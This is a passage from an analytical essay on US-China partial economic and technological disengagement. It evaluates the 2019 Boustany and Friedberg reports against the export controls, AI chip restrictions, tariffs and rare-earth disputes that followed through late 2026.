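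Many of the Chinese students who train as scientists in the United States would never take their knowledge back to China. The co-chairs cite an estimate that 83% of Chinese students who completed science and engineering doctorates in the United States between 2012 and 2015 planned to stay. At that rate, a ban on such students would turn away about five people who intended to stay for each one who didn't. Of those who earned degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics in 2005, 90% were still living and working in the United States ten years later. The first figure measures intentions, and the second describes people who graduated when China was much poorer, so later students might not do the same. Still, the co-chairs had good reason to think that a ban would deprive the United States of a lot of talent. It would also cost universities tuition fees and support the Chinese Communist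 Party's claim that America is the enemy of the Chinese people.

Boustany and Friedberg preferred to restrict Chinese researchers according to whom they worked for, rather than bar Chinese students from all science and engineering, from particular subjects, or from government-funded research. Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had found that China's military, the People's Liberation Army, sent several thousand researchers to Western universities over a decade, and that some were not fully open about their employers. Boustany and Friedberg wanted the United States to bar anyone it had reason to believe had ties to the Chinese military. They also wanted it to discourage joint research with military-linked institutions, and to ban such research where the American partners received federal money.

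A few thousand people, spread over ten years and several countries, are few compared with 51,000 doctoral students in one country at one time, so a ban on whole fields would mostly affect people with no military connection. But the narrower rule works only if officials can find out who has such a connection. Bianchi (2020), in *Fear Not Technological Disengagement and Competition with China*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, suggests a public database of Chinese military and defence-industry affiliations, which Chinese-speaking analysts would compile from open sources. This would help universities identify researchers who conceal their employers, but not civilians whom the party approaches later.

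The co-chairs accept this remaining risk from individuals, but not a similar risk from private Chinese companies. They also leave some decisions to universities and academics, who they think should avoid morally dubious work even when it is legal. Their example is Western scientists who helped develop facial-recognition software that can distinguish Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, from Han Chinese.

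### What export controls might cost

Before 2018, American export controls covered mainly items with a direct military use or an obvious dual use. The Export Control Reform Act required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing rules did not cover. Congress defined neither term, but it required officials to consider whether other countries were developing a technology and how a control would affect American research. Any technology controlled under this heading also counts as critical when officials review foreign investments under FIRRMA, so one decision can restrict both exports and investment.

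The Commerce Department was still working on the rules in 2019, and industry was alarmed. Companies that lose sales have less to spend on research. If they need licences to ship a product, or to let a Chinese engineer in their own laboratory work on it (a "deemed export"), they will develop products more slowly and may avoid some ideas. If a foreign rival sells something similar, China gets the technology anyway.

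In *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* (2019), a study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, Stephen Ezell and Caleb Foote estimated that controls could cost American companies $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years, depending on how restrictive the rules were. The losses would threaten 18,000 to 74,000 jobs. In a statement from ITIF (2019), Ezell urged "extreme caution" in choosing technologies to control. Ezell, a leading proponent of the objection that controls would harm the U.S. economy, was also a member of the NBR taskforce. Boustany and Friedberg cite his study and give their own response to it.

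The satellite industry offers a precedent for such limits. The American share of the market for commercial communications satellites fell by 19% after Congress imposed export controls in 1998, according to CSIS's *The Unintended Impacts of the U.S. Export Control Regime on U.S. Innovation*, which draws on ITIF research. The controls cost $2.4 billion in sales between 2003 and 2006. Almost a third of the affected companies changed their research spending to avoid funding regulated technologies, which is perhaps the most worrying result for a strategy that depends on American innovation.

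Some experts wanted to limit these costs by controlling only technologies with direct military applications. The co-chairs thought this impractical, because nobody can reliably tell at an early stage whether a technology will matter more for military or commercial use. They also thought it inadequate, because a country that loses its commercial lead will eventually lose the companies, skills and money that support its military lead. In their view, a country therefore can't treat economic and military competition as separate.

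The second argument seems stronger to me than the first.

Uncertainty about early-stage technologies also makes it hard to know which controls will help, and a broad list will restrict many products that never have a military use.

### Chip-making machinery before chips

To keep costs down, Boustany and Friedberg wanted officials to start with technologies in which the United States and a handful of friendly countries held a clear lead. When there are few suppliers, their governments can agree more easily and China has more trouble buying elsewhere. Their main example was equipment for making advanced semiconductors. A few companies and governments were already turning away Chinese attempts to acquire it, without a formal agreement, and the co-chairs thought aerospace might be similar. CNAS (2020), a Washington security think tank, gave another reason for caution about acting alone: American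 export controls date from an era of overwhelming technological dominance, and policymakers often use them as if it had never ended.

Allied cooperation answers only part of the industry objection, however. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, modelled a complete break in semiconductor trade with China, far more than the co-chairs proposed. American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. South Korean, European Union, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would gain about $62 billion between them, and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion. If the allies adopted the same controls, their companies couldn't take over American sales in China, but American companies would still lose those sales and their research budgets would still shrink.

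The co-chairs' other suggestion deals with this problem more directly, by controlling the machinery and knowledge needed to make high-end chips before controlling the chips themselves. Chips are hard to copy or reverse-engineer, so a customer who wants better ones has to come back to the seller, but one who buys the machines and learns to run them may eventually stop buying chips. Under this rule, China would remain partly dependent on the United States. American chip companies could keep their Chinese revenue, while equipment makers would bear most of the cost.

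Bianchi finds a precedent in the Industrial Revolution, when Britain banned exports of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled artisans. The bans proved impossible to enforce. He argues that they also targeted the wrong machines, because the machines that made textile machinery were more valuable. This precedent supports the co-chairs' focus on the means of production but gives less support to their wish to control skills, which travel with people. A strict rule on deemed exports could keep Chinese engineers out of the laboratories where the co-chairs hoped they would settle and work.

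Controls on chipmaking machinery also do not restrict how China uses chips it has already bought, including in weapons and surveillance systems. The American controls of 2022 covered both advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

### Where "partial" ends

The co-chairs' case against a military-only list creates a problem for the rest of their strategy, because if economic and military competition cannot be separated, almost any valuable technology becomes a candidate for control. Bateman's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asks in its foreword whether a partial separation would cut 15% of technological ties or 85%.

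The Carnegie Endowment's summary of Bateman's work describes a debate between "restrictionists", who think the technology relationship is zero-sum and favours Beijing, and "centrists", who want targeted defences and large investments at home. Boustany and Friedberg reason much like restrictionists, but most of their proposals are centrist, so their reasoning could justify much more than they recommend.

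Segal and colleagues offer a procedure for deciding what to restrict. Officials would examine a specific activity rather than a whole industry, name the risk it creates, and judge how it affects American objectives. If the effect is positive or neutral, they would leave the activity alone. If it is negative, they would ask whether a restriction would help, given who leads in the field and whether allies would join. Any restriction would also have to comply with American law and international obligations.

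They applied this approach to American investment in Chinese shares and bonds, a subject the co-chairs had set aside. Such investment seemed to help economic growth and finance China's move away from fossil fuels, but to harm American technological leadership and efforts to resist authoritarianism. Because the overall effect was unclear, they asked whether a ban would work. The New York Stock Exchange had removed three Chinese telecommunications companies after an order by Trump, but this had little practical effect on them, and mainland buyers increased their holdings. The United States had about 30% of the world's wealth and China 18%, so the United States would need help from the countries that held the other 52% to deny a Chinese company foreign capital.

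The co-chairs' semiconductor example would probably pass these tests, because the United States and its allies led in the equipment. But two groups of officials could follow the same procedure and draw very different boundaries, because the procedure can't determine what counts as a benefit. Segal and colleagues struggled to agree on whether to measure the overall benefit to the United States or its benefit relative to China's. For economic objectives, they chose overall benefit, within certain constraints. That standard may allow a trade that makes both countries richer even if China gains more. Boustany and Friedberg, who describe the rivalry as partly a struggle for relative economic gains, might well reject the same trade.

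Bianchi proposes much broader limits. His "cost-imposition" strategy would force China to spread its money and talent over more technologies than its planners can manage well. Besides wider export controls, he suggests sanctions and cyberattacks against foreign thieves of intellectual property. He also notes that the United States reportedly supplied the Soviet Union with flawed products during the Cold War. He expects American losses to last for years and China's more severe losses to last for decades. That expectation depends on his forecast that the United States would remain the leading innovator across a broad range of technologies for at least 15 to 20 years. If China found good substitutes sooner, American companies would have given up sales to delay China for a much shorter time.

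Even so, Bianchi writes that his strategy should not constrain China's development "for its own sake". The co-chairs give almost the same assurance about not holding China down, but their plan is much milder. Plans with similar good intentions can evidently differ widely in how much they restrict, so a usable boundary would have to name technologies and set conditions for lifting the controls.

### Artificial intelligence in the two reports

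Any such boundary is especially hard to draw for AI. Segal and colleagues call AI a general-purpose technology because it can raise productivity across the economy and speed up work on other technologies. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2026) treats the Export Control Reform Act as authority to control commercial AI, but notes that open-source software complicates the task. The government has no sale to license once a developer has published a program for anyone to download.

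Boustany and Friedberg mention AI only briefly. In the first report they suggest that consumers in developing countries could supply Chinese companies with large amounts of data for AI. They add that if the United States and China are truly in an AI "race", part of it will take place in the developing world. The second report mentions AI as a source of productivity for China, a technology that both American parties were willing to support with public money, and a threat to American jobs.

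The second report also covers military power and surveillance, but there the co-chairs write about technology in general. They warn that China's weapons could equal or surpass America's, and that the party could watch its citizens more closely than twentieth-century dictatorships did. AI is relevant to both warnings, but the co-chairs don't mention it in either or connect it with their advice on chip-making machinery. Neither report discusses AI accidents or the possibility of people losing control of AI systems.

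## Influence on US policy and the record from 2020 to 2026

After 2019 US policy moved towards partial disengagement in several respects, but there is little evidence that the two reports caused the change.

Press coverage is the most direct sign that the reports drew attention. Reuters' *Washington must stop trade war and work with allies* summarizes the November report and quotes Boustany, who said that Congress was "begging for alternatives to tariffs." As a former congressman, he probably knew what his old colleagues wanted, but he was also promoting his own report. Even if Congress wanted alternatives, it would not necessarily choose his.

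In the preface to an NBR volume on Indo-Pacific economies, Szalwinski and Wills (2023) write that "a consensus solidified" around partial disengagement in critical sectors once the costs of broader decoupling became clear. A note refers readers to Boustany and Friedberg's report. Szalwinski and Wills don't claim that the report produced the consensus, although they were senior executives at NBR, which had an interest in presenting its work as important.

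Several documents from Congress resemble the reports. In September 2020 the House China Task Force, a group of Republican members, made more than 400 recommendations, many on supply chains, technology and research. Five months later, *Beat China* (2021), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, proposed "targeted decoupling", along with more research funding, a stockpile of rare earths and an alternative to Huawei's equipment.

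These similarities are weak evidence of influence, however. Cotton's staff cite the same work by Alex Joske on Chinese military researchers that Boustany and Friedberg used, and people who read the same research can arrive at similar proposals independently. Cotton also wanted a harsher policy than they did. He listed slowing China's growth as an objective, and he would have barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from sensitive scientific fields.

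The timing also limits how much the reports could have caused. Congress passed the laws on investment screening and export controls in 2018, and Trump signed his order on telecommunications equipment six months before the second report came out. Boustany and Friedberg probably did more to explain and organize a policy already taking shape than to start it.

### The trade deal of January 2020

On January 15, 2020, the United States and China signed the Phase One agreement. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. It also made promises about intellectual property and forced technology transfer. The negotiators left most of the dispute over subsidies and state-owned companies for a second phase, which never produced an agreement.

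This was close to the superficial deal that the co-chairs had feared, with promises of large purchases but little change to China's industrial policy. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that China bought only 58% of the total it had promised and none of the additional $200 billion. The pandemic and Boeing's troubles with its 737 MAX airliner explain part of the shortfall, but the targets were unrealistic from the start.

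The co-chairs' expectations about enforcement were less accurate, since China came fairly close to accepting the United States as judge and enforcer. Either country could impose a penalty if consultations over its complaint failed. The other could not retaliate if the complaint was made in good faith, and its remedy for bad faith was to leave the agreement. But Washington did not use this power when the purchases fell short, so China lost very little by accepting it.

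### Why the controls extended to chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make advanced semiconductors. It also restricted the help Americans could give to Chinese factories making such chips. National security adviser Jake Sullivan described the approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a small number of technologies. Szalwinski and Wills cite this description together with his goal of as large a lead as possible to show how hard it is to define the boundaries of "partial" disengagement.

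The equipment controls closely matched the co-chairs' main example. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the most important foreign suppliers, announced their own restrictions in 2023. The chip controls, however, departed from the advice to restrict machinery and know-how first.

That advice made sense if the main danger was that China would learn to make its own advanced chips. But a buyer can use chips without knowing how to make them. With several thousand AI chips, a company can train a large model in a few months and then copy it as often as it likes. Selling chips to keep a customer dependent on future ones therefore still gives that customer the computing power to train models now.

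By 2022 US officials were trying to limit Chinese companies' computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the Commerce Department has expanded its controls in "fits and starts" since October 2022 to make it harder for Chinese companies to develop and deploy frontier AI.

Officials were still making the argument for keeping China dependent in 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended some chip sales by saying that Chinese developers would come to rely on American technology. His reasoning is similar to the co-chairs', but it works only while China is willing to buy. That year Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying chips that Nvidia, the leading American AI chipmaker, had designed to comply with US limits.

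### De-risking in 2023

In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for "de-risking", which means reducing specific dangerous dependencies on China while keeping most trade. That April Sullivan and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen both rejected decoupling in favour of the European term.

Szalwinski and Wills think the shift was mainly branding. Biden had kept most of Trump's tariffs, although most of them covered goods with no strategic importance. Investment screening and export controls still focused on a few advanced technologies. The approach therefore resembled partial disengagement in technology but not in trade. Boustany and Friedberg had wanted to lower tariffs on ordinary goods in exchange for Chinese concessions. In 2024 Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other strategic goods without negotiating cuts on the rest.

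The main new measure was an executive order of August 2023 on American investment in China. It led to rules that ban some investments in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and require investors to report others. The order addressed American investment because investors can bring Chinese companies expertise and contacts as well as capital. The 2019 proposals had dealt mainly with Chinese investment in the United States. Szalwinski and Wills describe the order as narrow and note that officials were working on it before they began to speak of de-risking.

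### Tariffs and rare earths since 2025

Trump returned to office in 2025 and imposed tariffs on nearly every country. The United States and China raised their tariffs on each other above 100% before agreeing to a truce. In April, China began requiring licences to export certain rare earths, and in October it greatly widened the controls (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met that autumn, China suspended the October controls. In return, the United States suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by those already on its blacklists.

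In 2019, Boustany and Friedberg warned about rare earths and hoped to keep US export controls separate from trade bargaining. Six years later, China could still use rare earths to obtain a concession on those controls.

The Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, and Almazora (2026), in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*, counts two court defeats for the tariff programme during the year. Other duties remained, and the tariff rate on Chinese goods was 36.5% in July, according to a Congressional Research Service figure in *As Xi meets Trump, who’s winning their trade war?* (2026).

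One part of the truce looks much like the selective ceasefire of 2019. Law360's *US, China Reach Deal On Tariff Cuts On $30B In Goods Each* reports that a joint trade body has agreed on $30 billion of nonsensitive goods from each country that could receive better tariff treatment. The co-chairs had proposed this sort of exchange, but wanted it to accompany a stable policy towards sensitive goods.

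In late November 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2026) found that 14 economies had harmed American commerce by building more manufacturing capacity than markets could justify. It proposed new tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the law Trump had used against China in 2018. According to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026), China would face a 20% tariff on top of at least some existing duties, and the rate could rise if negotiations go badly. The European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland would face 15%, in line with ceilings they had already accepted.

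Tariffs on allies contradict the strategy more clearly than any other recent measure. Boustany and Friedberg had counted on offering allies better access to the American market to win their cooperation. An ally that faces tariffs whether or not it cooperates has less to gain from cooperating, and if it sells less to the United States, it will need other customers, including China.

Ma (2026), in *US urged to fully implement consensus reached by two countries’ leaders*, reports that Japan objected to the findings and that the EU called them "absurd". The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious reason to emphasize quarrels between the US and its allies. But Gundermann (2026), writing for CSIS in *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings*, expects the tariffs to hurt American efforts to reduce excess capacity around the world.

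By early December the truce was still in place but looked weak. China had extended its suspension of the newer rare-earth controls only until January 10, 2027, while the two governments negotiated a broader deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The United States plans hearings on the new tariffs that month.

### Chip controls in December 2026

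The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but it now allows some sales of chips one level down. After the 2025 summit, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications individually in January 2026. In July, an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

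Sales then rose sharply and stopped. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family products in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese companies had also used restricted chips by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant", which Morrison Foerster gives in a unit of processing performance, equals roughly 760 H200 chips. The rule also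 adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will divert chips to China.

The remote-access rule follows from the decision to restrict computing power, since a Chinese company can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia just as it can on its own chips in Shanghai. It also shows how a small yard can grow, as the controls began with exports to China and now cover data centres around the world. But the new rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, an even broader licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025.

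Some senators want to go further and compel the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The co-chairs also wanted allies to impose controls, but in the dispute over Huawei they had advised against public threats.

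The story also reports a dispute within the administration over the delay in restricting Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. If so, the trade truce delayed a security measure, the kind of link between trade and security that the co-chairs had wanted to avoid.

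### Friedberg's later position

Friedberg kept most of the 2019 diagnosis in his book *Getting China Wrong* (2022). He argues that Western governments underestimated the Communist Party's determination to stay in power and its skill at doing so. He recommends partial economic disengagement as part of a wider strategy that includes stronger military deterrence, political mobilization at home and open opposition to the party's ideas.

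Two years later, in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Stopping the Next China Shock*, Friedberg turned to China's growing exports of cars and other manufactured goods. If one country puts up barriers, Chinese companies can send the same goods elsewhere, so he wanted the affected countries to coordinate their defences. The first report had already warned that a bilateral deal might divert Chinese goods to Europe and Asia. In 2019 Friedberg and Boustany had looked for tariffs to remove and concentrated their permanent limits on security and technology, but by 2024 Friedberg wanted to protect a much larger part of manufacturing.

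Friedberg was also a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body created by Congress, when it published its 2024 report. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match or surpass people at all mental tasks. The 2019 reports had barely discussed AI. The recommendation is weak evidence of Friedberg's own views, because the commission made it as a group and its most visible advocate was another commissioner, Jacob Helberg.

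Friedberg was still working on the subject in late 2026. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank with which he is affiliated, scheduled a conversation with him for November 10. The event announcement, *China, America, and the Fragmentation of the Global Economy* (2026), presents de-risking and decoupling in strategic industries as the forces that will define the US-China economic relationship. This separation is still selective, although "fragmentation" suggests a less orderly process than the one he and Boustany had planned.

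### Have the restrictions changed China's course?

Scott Lincicome, a trade specialist at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The US Is Badly Losing Its Trade War with China* (2026) that American restrictions since 2018 have done little to change China's trajectory and have imposed significant costs on American companies and consumers.

The trade figures support much of this. *US steps up economic war against China* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist outlet hostile to the tariffs, says Chinese exports to the United States fell by almost 30% in 2025 and by a further 23% in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies found buyers elsewhere, and some of their goods probably reached Americans through factories in Southeast Asia and Mexico. China's total trade surplus reached a record $1.19 trillion in 2025 and had already passed $1 trillion by October 2026.

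Seth (2026), in *US firms pay price for Trump’s China tariffs, export controls, study finds*, describes a survey of American companies in the US-China Business Council, a business lobby. The survey found lost sales and few signs of production returning to the United States. These companies have an interest in easier trade with China, but they are also the most likely to know what the restrictions cost them.

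Boustany and Friedberg's strategy was meant to reduce dangerous dependencies and preserve a US lead in critical technologies. They never promised to reduce China's surplus, and they wanted Americans to keep buying many Chinese goods, so the surplus is not a good test of partial disengagement. The rare-earth dispute supports Lincicome on dependencies, but the evidence on technology is more mixed.

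Chinese AI companies have stayed close to their American rivals. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, impressed Western researchers with a model it released in December 2024 and had trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 controls, and Washington banned its sale to China in 2023. DeepSeek's success therefore partly reflects a gap in the 2022 rules. It also shows that good engineers can make up for some of the computing power they lack.

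Chinese AI companies do face a shortage of advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on these chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. A year later, its researchers wrote that their newest model lagged the leading American ones in world knowledge because they had trained it with less computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

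This evidence does not isolate the effect of the controls. American companies also had more money and an earlier start, and Chinese companies could still buy weaker chips, smuggle better ones or rent them abroad. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI somewhat by making computing power scarcer and more expensive, but they have not kept Chinese companies from building models only months behind the best. They have also given those companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, which may reduce American leverage later.

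Supporters of the 2019 strategy could reply that the government adopted the restrictions and neglected the rest of the plan. The United States did not join the CPTPP or build the partial open trading system, and it put tariffs on the countries whose help it needed. Federal research spending fell in 2025. Without allied markets and new research, the United States had to rely on the restrictions more than Boustany and Friedberg intended.

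This reply is fair but incomplete. Congress did pass the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, which provided about $39 billion to subsidize semiconductor factories, and the Dutch and Japanese export controls were a success for cooperation. The missing parts of the strategy were also the hardest to carry out, because they required Congress to find money, allies to accept economic losses, and successive presidents to keep the same policy for years. A government can impose an export control in a few weeks, so that part was always likely to come first.
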